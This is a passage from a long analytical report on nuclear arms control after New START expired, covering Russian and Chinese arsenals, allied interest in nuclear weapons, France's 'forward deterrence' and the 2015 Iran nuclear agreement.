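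Stored warheads set another limit. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads, of which some 1,770 are deployed, leaving about 1,900 in reserve. The same researchers count only about 810 strategic warheads in Russian storage, enough to increase Russia's deployed force by about 45 per cent. Russia would need more stored strategic warheads to reach their theoretical maximum increase of up to 60 per cent.

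### Would the end of the treaty start a race?

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began adding warheads. The figures above only partly support her warning. The United States appears to have more strategic warheads in reserve and more room on its missiles, so any Russian advantage would have to come from adding warheads faster.

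American planners have reason to doubt how quickly they could expand their deployed arsenal. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time, and uploading, which means putting old warheads back on working missiles, would compete for the same money and skilled people. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the new American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. But Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Neither programme suggests that a rapid build-up is imminent, although uploading is much easier than building new missiles.

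Heather Williams, an analyst at CSIS, argues in *Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means* that the treaty's expiry need not start an arms race. She defines a race as a cycle in which each side builds up in direct response to the other, and finds that the recent record does not look like one. She writes that if this is a race, the United States is losing it. Between 2010 and the treaty's expiry, the United States cut its land-based long-range missiles by 11 per cent and its submarine-launched missiles by 17 per cent. Over the same period, Russia increased its submarine-launched missiles by about 20 per cent, and China increased its land-based long-range missiles by 88 per cent.

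These percentages show that American restraint did not stop Russia and China from building. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened without that restraint. The treaty required much of the American reduction, and Russia, despite having more missiles, stayed at or near the same limit on deployed warheads. China started from a small force, so a modest number of new missiles is a large percentage increase. Williams also looks mainly at missiles and aircraft, whereas New START's most important limit was on warheads.

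Williams wants a more varied American arsenal, and possibly a somewhat larger one. Gottemoeller warned about what would happen if the United States expanded its arsenal, so the two could both be right about New START's expiry and still disagree about what the United States should do next.

Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that he favours a modest upload because China's growing force gives American planners more targets. If planners assign two warheads to each Chinese missile silo, 100 new silos require 200 warheads, about an eighth of the total New START allowed. Under the treaty, planners had to take those warheads from other targets, most of them presumably Russian.

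Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, objected that Russia and China would increase their numbers too, leaving the United States with the problem it started with. Her objection is strongest for Russia, because foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Moscow would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The Kremlin could therefore treat warheads the United States added to target Chinese silos as a reason to load more warheads onto its own missiles. This is the three-sided problem from Richardson's model, in which a stable balance between two states becomes unstable once a third state's arsenal is growing.

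The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* proposes about 2,400 deployed American warheads, which would clearly release Russia from Lavrov's pledge. It argues that the United States must be able to deter several nuclear-armed adversaries. If the American force is already too small to do that, expanding it may be worthwhile even if it provokes some Russian response. The main dispute is over how much the added warheads would strengthen deterrence, which cannot be settled by counting missiles and warheads.

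### What has changed since February

There is no public evidence that either side has uploaded warheads on a large scale. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and appeared to be within the old treaty limits. Their total can exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads without a breach because they count all the weapons kept at bomber bases and the treaty did not. However, they place about 1,596 of those warheads on missiles, which is slightly above the limit. The uncertainty in the estimate is larger than that difference, so Russia could be slightly over the limit.

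The estimate for Russia was also higher than the year-earlier figure of about 1,718 that the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites. This does not mean that Russia reacted to the expiry, because Kristensen and Korda had already revised their estimate of Russian deployments for January, before the treaty ran out. They estimated that the United States had about 1,370 warheads on missiles in February, well below the old limit.

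Outsiders could easily miss a small upload of warheads. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are inside each missile, and the inspections that could show this ended six years ago. The treaty's expiry also ended each side's legal commitment not to interfere with the other's satellites. CFR points out that if an early-warning satellite now fails or goes blind, analysts may be quicker to suspect the start of an attack. This could affect the risk of a catastrophic war as much as adding a few hundred warheads to already enormous arsenals.

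American strategy may be moving away from a large build-up. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and the head of US Strategic Command previewed new nuclear guidance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the guidance will put less weight on "damage limitation", which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they land. Damage limitation requires more American warheads whenever the enemy adds missiles, so this change would weaken Long's case for uploading.

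The same guidance would give short-range nuclear weapons a larger role in regional wars. The United States might avoid a race in long-range weapons but become more ready to use smaller ones first. Officials say that these options are meant to deter and that Russia and China have been expanding their own regional nuclear forces. But if deterrence failed, nobody knows whether a nuclear war that began with small weapons would stay limited.

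### Does American policy explain China's build-up?

China has never belonged to a treaty limiting its long-range nuclear weapons. NTI cites a US Defense Department estimate that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to a little over 600 warheads, and may reach 1,000 by 2030. China has also built three large fields of missile silos in its north. According to Kristensen and Korda, the Defense Department believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into them, and by January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based long-range missiles than either the United States or Russia. It still has far fewer warheads than either country.

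The end of New START cannot have caused this build-up. Outside analysts found the silo fields in satellite images in the summer of 2021, over four years before the treaty expired and a few months after Biden had extended it. Construction was already under way. China kept building after the extension, even if it had earlier expected the treaty to lapse in 2021, as nearly happened.

The American exit from the INF Treaty in 2019 fits the timing of the build-up better. It allowed the United States to base medium-range missiles in Asia, where they could threaten Chinese forces. But China must have spent some time planning its three silo fields before digging started, and the public record does not show when its leaders decided to build them. China had also been building up its own medium-range missiles for years, since the INF Treaty never applied to it.

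Analysts offer several motives for China's build-up, with different implications about American influence. One is to have a force large enough to survive a surprise attack and retaliate despite American missile defences. Kristensen and Korda think that keeping some warheads on missiles, together with the early-warning system China is developing, would strengthen its ability to retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists describes the build-up as a response to what Beijing sees as a growing threat from other military powers.

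If China is expanding its arsenal mainly so that it can survive an American first strike, American power explains a good deal of the build-up, and recent shifts in American policy explain much less. Presidents who signed arms treaties and presidents who left them all sought the ability to destroy enemy missiles before launch. New START limited the number of American warheads but left enough to threaten a force as small as China's.

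Williams instead emphasises regional ambitions, and argues that Russia and China rely more on nuclear weapons partly to intimidate American allies and divide them from Washington. She puts the growth in China's intermediate-range missiles since 2010 at 635 per cent. This growth is consistent with her argument, because such missiles can reach American allies and bases in Asia but not the American mainland. However, some of them can carry conventional warheads, and China would also want them to attack the bases from which American forces might strike it.

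The silos fit the survival motive better than the regional one. China could have both motives, and it now has a much larger economy to pay for the forces that each would require.

On 6 February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the United States the "culprit for the aggravation of [the] arms race". He was replying to an American speech criticising China, years after China built the silos, so his statement is poor evidence of why it built them. China has more consistently said that the United States and Russia must cut first because they have far more weapons. This explains why China refuses limits, but not why its arsenal began growing so fast around 2020, since the gap between the arsenals had been wider before.

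The influence probably ran more clearly from China to the United States. In *The next era of nuclear arms control*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2026) defended the move away from bilateral treaties by pointing to the combined challenge from Russia and China. American officials cited the growth of China's arsenal as a reason not to renew the old limits, and advocates of uploading warheads cite China's silos. The Chinese build-up helped to bring about the treaty's end, although the timing might suggest that the treaty's end caused the build-up.

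The warhead estimates since then show no acceleration. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) estimated roughly 500 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*. They put the number at about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* and again in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, published in July. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 warheads during 2025. It would need to add about 75 a year after 2025 to have 1,000 by the end of 2030.

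These numbers are too uncertain, and February is too recent, to show that the treaty's expiry had no effect. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, published by the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, Schneider (2026) quotes the Pentagon's finding that production slowed in 2024 but distrusts it. A former head of US Strategic Command said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. New warheads also take time to make, so a Chinese reaction to the treaty's end might not be visible for several years.

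If the United States deployed a large number of its stored warheads, that would test its influence on China's build-up better than the expiry of New START has. It would add to the threat that China says it faces, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that larger American and Russian arsenals would make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept limits. But any Chinese reaction would be hard to distinguish from the growth that the Pentagon already expects.

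### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Soon after the treaty expired, the Trump administration began meeting the other powers to seek a new treaty that included China. After preparatory meetings in Washington, American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet a Chinese one the next day, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. These meetings did not lead to negotiations. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that Moscow and Washington had no dialogue on arms control and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

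Trump raised three-way talks again when Xi Jinping visited the United States in September. The Kremlin's spokesman responded that talks between Russia and the United States were "long overdue" (The News International, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November.

The last of the four short points in their joint declaration concerns nuclear weapons. In the text that Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say that their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration gives no date or list of participants for the dialogue. It contains no limit on any weapon, no means of verification and no promise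 to negotiate reductions. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in January 2022, which also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The five have held regular nuclear discussions since 2010 without agreeing on any cuts. In December 2026 there were still no negotiations with Russia or China, separately or together.

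The declaration is new only in that China endorsed a three-way nuclear dialogue with the two larger nuclear powers. China had resisted anything resembling three-way arms control, and in 2024 it suspended an earlier dialogue with the United States because of arms sales to Taiwan. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing may have been able to accept both steps because neither requires it to give up any weapons.

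*From declaration to feasibility*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), suggests that the United States, Russia and China start by agreeing to warn one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily warned other countries before it test-fired long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A three-way agreement would make it less likely that one country mistakes another's test for an attack.

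ECFR's most ambitious suggestion is a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each for the United States, Russia and China, the same number as in New START. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would probably stay under it even with a missile in every launcher. Because Beijing would have the same limit as its rivals, the proposal might weaken its usual objection. But if China would stay under the limit anyway, the limit would not slow its build-up. It also would not cover warheads, so all three countries could keep adding them to their existing missiles.

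## Doubts about US protection and allies' interest in nuclear weapons

In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty countries that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of the fourteen US allies in NATO had considered it, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. American protection did not stop these allies from considering nuclear weapons, but it may have stopped most of them from building any, since Britain and France were the only NATO allies that did.

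### Why the promise is hard to believe

Extended deterrence requires a government to risk its own cities to protect an ally. If Russia destroyed an American city, few people would doubt that the United States would retaliate. If Russia attacked Poland, a US president who used nuclear weapons might save Warsaw, but at the risk of losing New York. Van Hooft (2026) explains in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that such a war would threaten the survival of the ally and probably of the attacker. The United States is an ocean away and could stay out. European doubts grew after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also reach American cities.

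The promise does not have to be certain to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit by seizing an ally and lose 19 if the United States responded with nuclear weapons. If p is the chance of that response, an attack is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 19

which is negative once p is above 5 per cent. But a 5 per cent chance of help is little comfort to the ally, which would suffer terribly in any war, even one that its side won. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, quotes Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the late 1960s, who thought it took 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians and 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. If Healey was right, a president who casts doubt on an alliance can push allies towards their own weapons long before anyone is tempted to attack them.

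The United States has tried to make its promise more believable by stationing troops in allied countries, where any large attack would kill Americans. It also keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at bases in five NATO countries. Under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, allied aircraft could deliver some of these bombs in a war if the US president authorised it.

### Statistical evidence

Bleek and Lorber (*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, 2013) found that countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed state were significantly less likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. They combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea. Gartzke and Kroenig (*Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, 2014) report that security guarantees were associated with a lower likelihood of exploring, pursuing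 or acquiring nuclear weapons, and call the relationship robust.

Earlier studies had disagreed, so Bleek and Lorber re-examined them to find out why and compiled better data on which countries had a guarantee. The older data contained errors that can hide a real effect. Sukin shows that a standard list of defence pacts left out the 1953 treaty between the United States and South Korea, even though South Korea's nuclear guarantee is one of the most prominent. Some studies also counted American pacts with Latin American countries that involved no nuclear promise.

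Even a robust correlation does not prove that US guarantees caused nuclear restraint, because the United States chooses whom to protect. If it mainly protects countries in great danger, which also have the most reason to want nuclear weapons, the correlation understates the effect of protection. If countries that had already decided against nuclear weapons were more likely to receive guarantees, the correlation overstates that effect.

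Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* found strong evidence that having American or other foreign nuclear weapons on its soil reduces a country's motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. The result for alliances is hard to reconcile with Bleek and Lorber's. Differences among alliances may partly explain this. The political scientist Neil Narang found that client states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons when the alliance was more precise and had stronger institutions.

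Writing for LSE (2014), Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser report on all 23 publicly known foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000. They find that the alliance deters attackers but the presence of the weapons does not. This is almost the opposite of Reiter's conclusion about stationed weapons, but the two are compatible because Reiter studied what restrains the ally rather than what deters its enemy. On Healey's figures, bombs on German soil could do a lot to reassure Germans without doing much to deter Moscow.

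### When a credible promise is frightening

Allies can also worry that the United States will be too ready to use nuclear weapons. Sukin tested this in an experiment in April and May 2021 with 1,233 people in Britain, who read that Russia had attacked a NATO country. Sukin randomly varied whether Russia had used nuclear weapons, whether the expected American response was nuclear or conventional, and whether British military officials thought that response very likely or very unlikely. Participants then said whether they approved of further investment in British nuclear weapons.

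Approval of national nuclear weapons was 36 per cent when an American nuclear response was very likely, 33 per cent when a nuclear response was very unlikely, and 30 per cent when a conventional response was very likely. If American protection is a substitute for national weapons, approval should have been lowest in the first case. Approval was also about 36 per cent when even a conventional response was very unlikely, so a strong nuclear promise reassured people no more than a very weak conventional one.

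These differences are small, and the main effect was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only one of three models. Britain also already has nuclear weapons, and spending more on an existing arsenal is a much smaller step than building a first one. The experiment is better evidence that a credible promise may fail to reassure the public than that such a promise leads allies to acquire nuclear weapons.

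The fear it points to is real, though. About half of the participants trusted the United States with nuclear weapons only a little or not at all. In the 1950s, some British ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to restrain Washington. *Fit for Purpose*, the Stimson Center's 2025 survey of foreign policy elites in 24 allied countries, found that allies feared being dragged into a war as much as being left alone in one. A US president who tries to reassure Estonia by sounding tougher may therefore alarm people in Britain.

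### South Korea in the 1970s

In 1970 the Nixon administration told South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, that it would withdraw one of the two American divisions in the country. The 7th Infantry Division, with about 20,000 troops, left the following year. The withdrawal came at a bad time for South Korea, because North Korean commandos had tried to kill Park in January 1968. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* warns that abrupt, unilateral cuts in American commitments can alarm allies enough to make them consider nuclear weapons, and notes that this happened during the Cold War.

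Park started a secret nuclear weapons programme, and his government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can fuel a bomb, and obtaining it is among the hardest parts of building one.

The United States paid closer attention to such purchases after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Between 1974 and 1976, American officials pressed South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty and give up the French plant. They warned that the plant would endanger the alliance and American financing for South Korea's nuclear power stations. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and cancelled the plant early in 1976.

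The problem returned the next year, when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could discourage a weapons programme by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had the umbrella and American nuclear weapons were on its territory. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, and South Korea never built a bomb. But Lanoszka notes that it was still breaking the rules on the peaceful use of nuclear material in the early 1980s.

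The programme began after the first withdrawal, which supports the view that the withdrawal mattered. Park had other reasons to doubt the United States, including its opening to China and its retreat from Vietnam, but those were also American policy shifts. North Korea's hostility was an independent motive, although it had existed for two decades before South Korea started a weapons programme.

South Korea does not fit Reiter's findings well. It hosted American nuclear weapons throughout its secret nuclear weapons programme, yet its leaders seem to have cared more about American troops. Lanoszka argues that allies generally care more about troops, because troops can fight and are a visible sign of the US promise to defend them. Reiter's statistics may not reflect this if a sudden withdrawal matters more than the number of troops in an ordinary year. Allies get used to a garrison of almost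 any size, but they learn something new about the government protecting them when it makes a large unilateral cut.

### Why stopping a programme is harder than preventing one

Lanoszka's main conclusion is that the United States can more easily prevent an ally from becoming interested in nuclear weapons than end that interest once it has begun. To end it, the United States has to restore the ally's trust in its promise of protection, often while the reasons for doubt remain. Threatening to withdraw more troops can make the ally want nuclear weapons even more. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological pressure works best, provided the ally depends on American money or reactors. South Korea did, and its programme was at an early stage, so it was easier to pressure than West Germany or Japan.

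Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* examines West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that a protector may need to threaten to abandon its ally to stop it from seeking nuclear weapons. Lanoszka doubts that such a threat could end an interest in nuclear weapons that the fear of abandonment had created.

A threat to withdraw protection only if an ally refuses a demand may be the answer, because the ally can keep its protection by complying. In an anonymous survey conducted between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy experts and officials from sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for their own country getting nuclear weapons from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). About half of them worked or had worked for their governments.

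| Situation | Average support | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 | — |
| The US refuses to defend the country, or withdraws all its forces from it | 2.35 | 24% |
| The US refuses to defend the country unless it spends more on defence | 2.18 | 15% |
| The country doubles its defence spending over five years | 2.06 | 8% |

Unconditional abandonment raised support for nuclear weapons the most, and the conditional threat raised it less. Even after losing American protection, the average respondent stayed below 3, the neutral point on the scale, and so still opposed nuclear weapons. Nearly half of respondents named the alliance as the most important reason their government was not seeking the bomb, but many also mentioned international norms and national identity. Those reasons would remain if the Americans left, which may help explain the continued opposition.

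The sample was small and not representative of European officials. Some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in nuclear weapons to discourage the United States from leaving, in which case the true effects are even smaller. Officials may also react very differently to actual abandonment than to an imagined case. The threat in the survey concerned defence spending, so the survey does not directly test Gerzhoy's claim about threats against a nuclear programme.

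South Korean experts seem more willing to reconsider their opposition to nuclear weapons. In a survey that the political scientist Victor Cha published in 2024, 53 per cent opposed getting them. But a majority said they would support it if that November's US election, which Donald Trump went on to win, restored an "America First" policy that denigrated allies and sought to pull back.

### American signals in 2025 and 2026

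The Trump administration's National Defense Strategy, published in January 2026, says that the United States will still extend nuclear deterrence to NATO. It also says that Europe must take "primary responsibility for its own defense" (Flatoff 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*) and calls Russia a "manageable threat" to NATO's eastern members. Van Hooft points out a tension between extending nuclear deterrence to Europe and making Europe primarily responsible for its own defense. If fewer Americans would be in the way of a Russian attack, the United States has less at stake, and its nuclear promise becomes harder to believe even if the wording stays the same.

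Other American actions alarmed allies more. The administration said it would acquire Greenland, which belongs to NATO member Denmark, by any means necessary. It went to war with Iran without notifying its allies, then criticised them for not sending their navies and threatened to leave NATO. In *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026), the European Nuclear Study Group warns that ambiguity, delays and mixed signals can open a gap in deterrence even if the US never formally withdraws its guarantee.

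Some of this shift would probably have happened under another president. The Biden administration's 2022 defence strategy also ranked China above Russia, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China's rise is a much weaker explanation for threats against an ally's territory, and Biden seems very unlikely to have made such threats.

*The Europeanization of Deterrence* (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026) reports that changes to American forces in Europe were still limited as of March 2026. Washington has so far avoided the large troop withdrawals that, if Lanoszka is right, are most likely to lead an ally to start a nuclear weapons programme.

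### France expands its arsenal

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that he had ordered an increase in France's nuclear arsenal, which independent analysts estimate at about 290 warheads. France will no longer publish the arsenal's size. Macron also announced a policy called "forward deterrence", under which European allies will consult regularly with France and take part in its nuclear exercises. France may also temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory.

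Clapp's *Nuclear deterrence in Europe and the French 'forward deterrence' initiative* stresses the limits of France's offer. The French president alone will decide whether to use the weapons, and allies will not help plan their use. Macron also said that the policy was not a formal guarantee and would not replace NATO's nuclear mission. France is therefore formally promising less than the United States does.

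France faces the same problem of credibility with a much smaller arsenal, but its location helps, because it would find it harder than the United States to stay out of a war in Europe. In the example above, a small chance of French retaliation might be enough to deter Russia, but it would take much more to reassure Poland or Estonia.

Eight countries had agreed to take part in Macron's plan by late March: Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Macron expects the plan to take five to ten years, but he must leave office in 2027. The far-right National Rally led the polls when Tabatabai and Drennan wrote, and its leader, Marine Le Pen, wants allies that host French forces to give France something in return. The French promise could therefore change after an election, and Europeans have started to doubt the American promise partly for the same reason.

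American policy only partly explains France's extra warheads. Macron also cited Russian aggression, the spread of nuclear weapons and the collapse of arms control. France originally built its arsenal partly because its leaders concluded from the defeat of 1940 that they could not trust anyone else to defend the country. The offer to allies is easier to trace to doubts about Washington, since European governments would have little use for it if they fully trusted the American guarantee.

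### Talk and actual programmes

German and Polish leaders now discuss nuclear weapons in ways that would have been shocking a decade ago. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that European states were discussing a joint nuclear umbrella, but he insisted that Germany would not have its own nuclear weapons. In polls, most Germans agree with him on both points. Poland has gone further by signalling that it may eventually need its own weapons. In practice it has sought a place in NATO's nuclear sharing and joined the French exercises, which would both tie it more closely to a nuclear-armed ally.

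CNAS's *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025) says that getting nuclear weapons has become a legitimate policy goal in Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Van Hooft finds support for the idea among officials and the public in Japan and South Korea. But South Korean leaders have asked Washington about nuclear sharing, and in April 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol reaffirmed his country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

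To build a nuclear arsenal, a country has to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, design and test a warhead, fit it to a missile or aircraft, and train people to use it. None of these governments is known to have started. Talk of a bomb can also be a way to get something else, such as more American troops or a larger role in nuclear planning.

The countries differ in how quickly they could build nuclear weapons. Japan can already enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, but South Korea's agreements with the United States still barred it from reprocessing when Lanoszka wrote in 2018. Clapp thinks new European nuclear powers are unlikely in the foreseeable future because of their treaty obligations and the cost and difficulty of developing the weapons. Van Hooft expects more countries to hedge, which means preparing technically without deciding to build a weapon, but does not expect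 several to race for the bomb.

For now, allies are mostly buying accurate, long-range conventional missiles. Van Hooft calls this the most concrete result of their doubts about American protection. These missiles may reduce allies' desire for nuclear weapons, but they would also provide a way to deliver such weapons. They could also make a crisis more dangerous, because a Russian commander who sees one coming may not know whether it carries a nuclear warhead, or whether the command centre it destroys also controls Russian nuclear forces.

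These arms purchases began before Trump returned to office, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have led Europeans to buy more weapons under any American president. It is also too early to rule out secret nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea started one soon after the United States withdrew troops in 1971, but outsiders learned about it only later.

### Would more nuclear democracies be safer?

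Some American writers think Washington should accept or even welcome its allies having nuclear weapons, an idea known as "friendly proliferation". Trump suggested during his 2016 campaign that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own, though he also worried about nuclear weapons spreading. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, mentioned the idea in his earlier think tank work. In office, he has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, according to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*.

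Supporters of allies acquiring nuclear weapons have a good answer to doubts about US protection, because a South Korean threat to retaliate for an attack on Seoul would be more credible than an American one. An ally with its own weapons might deter an attack more reliably, cost the United States less, and leave the United States freer to stay out of regional wars or concentrate on China.

Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, replies that the United States would stay exposed for as long as the alliance lasted. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed islands, Tokyo would still expect American help and China would still plan to strike American bases, but Washington would have less control over how the war developed. In 2024, South Korean President Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang, apparently hoping to provoke an attack that would let him declare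 martial law. Dalton argues that this would have been even more dangerous if South Korea had possessed nuclear weapons. The episode also casts doubt on the assumption that democracies will always handle such weapons responsibly.

The most dangerous period may come before the new arsenal is ready. Dalton thinks a country might remain vulnerable until it has about 100 weapons that could survive an attack. Until then, its enemies would have a reason to strike, and its neighbours could impose sanctions. Countries near their enemies would also have very little time to decide whether to launch. Their leaders might let military commanders use the weapons without further orders, which would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

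Each new nuclear state also adds pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war. In East Asia the United States faces three nuclear rivals: Russia, China and North Korea. If South Korea and Japan each built nuclear weapons to deter the same three, the number of hostile nuclear pairs would rise from three to nine. Some pairs would be more dangerous than others, and a war over Seoul could already become nuclear because the United States has promised to defend South Korea. But with South Korea and Japan armed, two more governments would be able to start a nuclear war.

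Dalton is less convincing on the risks of depending on an unreliable US guarantee. He deliberately does not revisit the debate over the benefits of friendly proliferation, so he does not estimate how much better an ally's own weapons might deter Russia or China. If the United States were certain to leave the alliance, a South Korean arsenal might prevent a war that South Korea would otherwise lose. The case for an arsenal is much weaker while the guarantee still has some value, because building one could end the alliance. Dalton notes that US law would require sanctions and that Washington might decide a nuclear-armed ally could look after itself.

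Cost is another problem. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in January 2026 that Europeans would have to spend 10 per cent of national income on defence, instead of 5, to defend themselves without the United States. He was trying to keep the alliance together, so the figure may be an overestimate. But new nuclear states have usually found that they still need strong conventional forces, because a threat to start a nuclear war over a small attack is hard to believe.

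Allies can also change sides or pass on nuclear technology. The United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it needed help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistan later became a source of bomb technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya. Dalton adds that if the United States helped its allies get nuclear weapons, Russia and China would have less reason not to help theirs. The risks seem to outweigh the benefits, especially when it comes to global catastrophe, because the benefits go mainly to the countries that arm, while a nuclear war could harm everyone.

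The United States may find it harder to stop an ally from building nuclear weapons today than it did in the 1970s. Threatening to withdraw protection works only if the ally otherwise expects to keep it, and Dalton suspects that allies have already accounted for the possibility of American abandonment. Washington still has some economic leverage. South Korea relies heavily on nuclear power and wants to export more reactors, so restrictions on nuclear trade could hurt both its power supply and its exports.

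## The Iran nuclear agreement: a commitment reversed after an election

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme for ten to fifteen years in return for relief from economic sanctions. The United States left the agreement less than three years later, after Donald Trump replaced Barack Obama as president. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs. Any government that negotiates with the United States now has to consider whether the next president will keep the agreement.

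### What the agreement limited

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, or 7 atoms in every 1,000, is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at great speed, and most of the work comes early. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms has to remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, and another 179 to reach 60 per cent. It then has to remove only about 4 more to reach 90 per cent, which is weapons-grade.

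Iran negotiated the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. These were its main limits on uranium:

| | Before | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |

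The earlier figures for centrifuges and kilograms of enriched uranium come from an overview from Senator Manchin's office. Iran also agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and to rebuild its reactor at Arak so it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore for 25.

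The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This does not include the time to build the bomb itself. The Obama administration estimated that the agreement would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

The small stockpile limit accounted for much of the extra time Iran would have needed to produce material for a bomb. The limit of 300 kilograms applied to uranium gas, which would contain only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. A bomb takes about 25 kilograms by the IAEA's usual measure, so Iran would have had to enrich a lot of new uranium, with fewer centrifuges, while inspectors were watching.

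### Trump's reasons for leaving

On 8 May 2018, in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) announced that the United States would withdraw from the agreement and restore its sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire, that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, and that the agreement did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He also cited documents that Israel had published a week earlier about Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. He said that if he let the agreement stand, there would soon be a nuclear arms race in the Middle East.

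He argued that Iran could come very close to having a bomb even if it fully complied. He did not accuse Iran of exceeding the limits.

The criticism about expiry had some merit. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Iran could start building advanced centrifuges in the eighth year, which would give it a "surge capacity" when the first limits ended. The agreement reduced this risk by requiring Iran to build them without rotors, the parts that spin, and store them under IAEA monitoring. But breakout time would still have shrunk after the tenth year.

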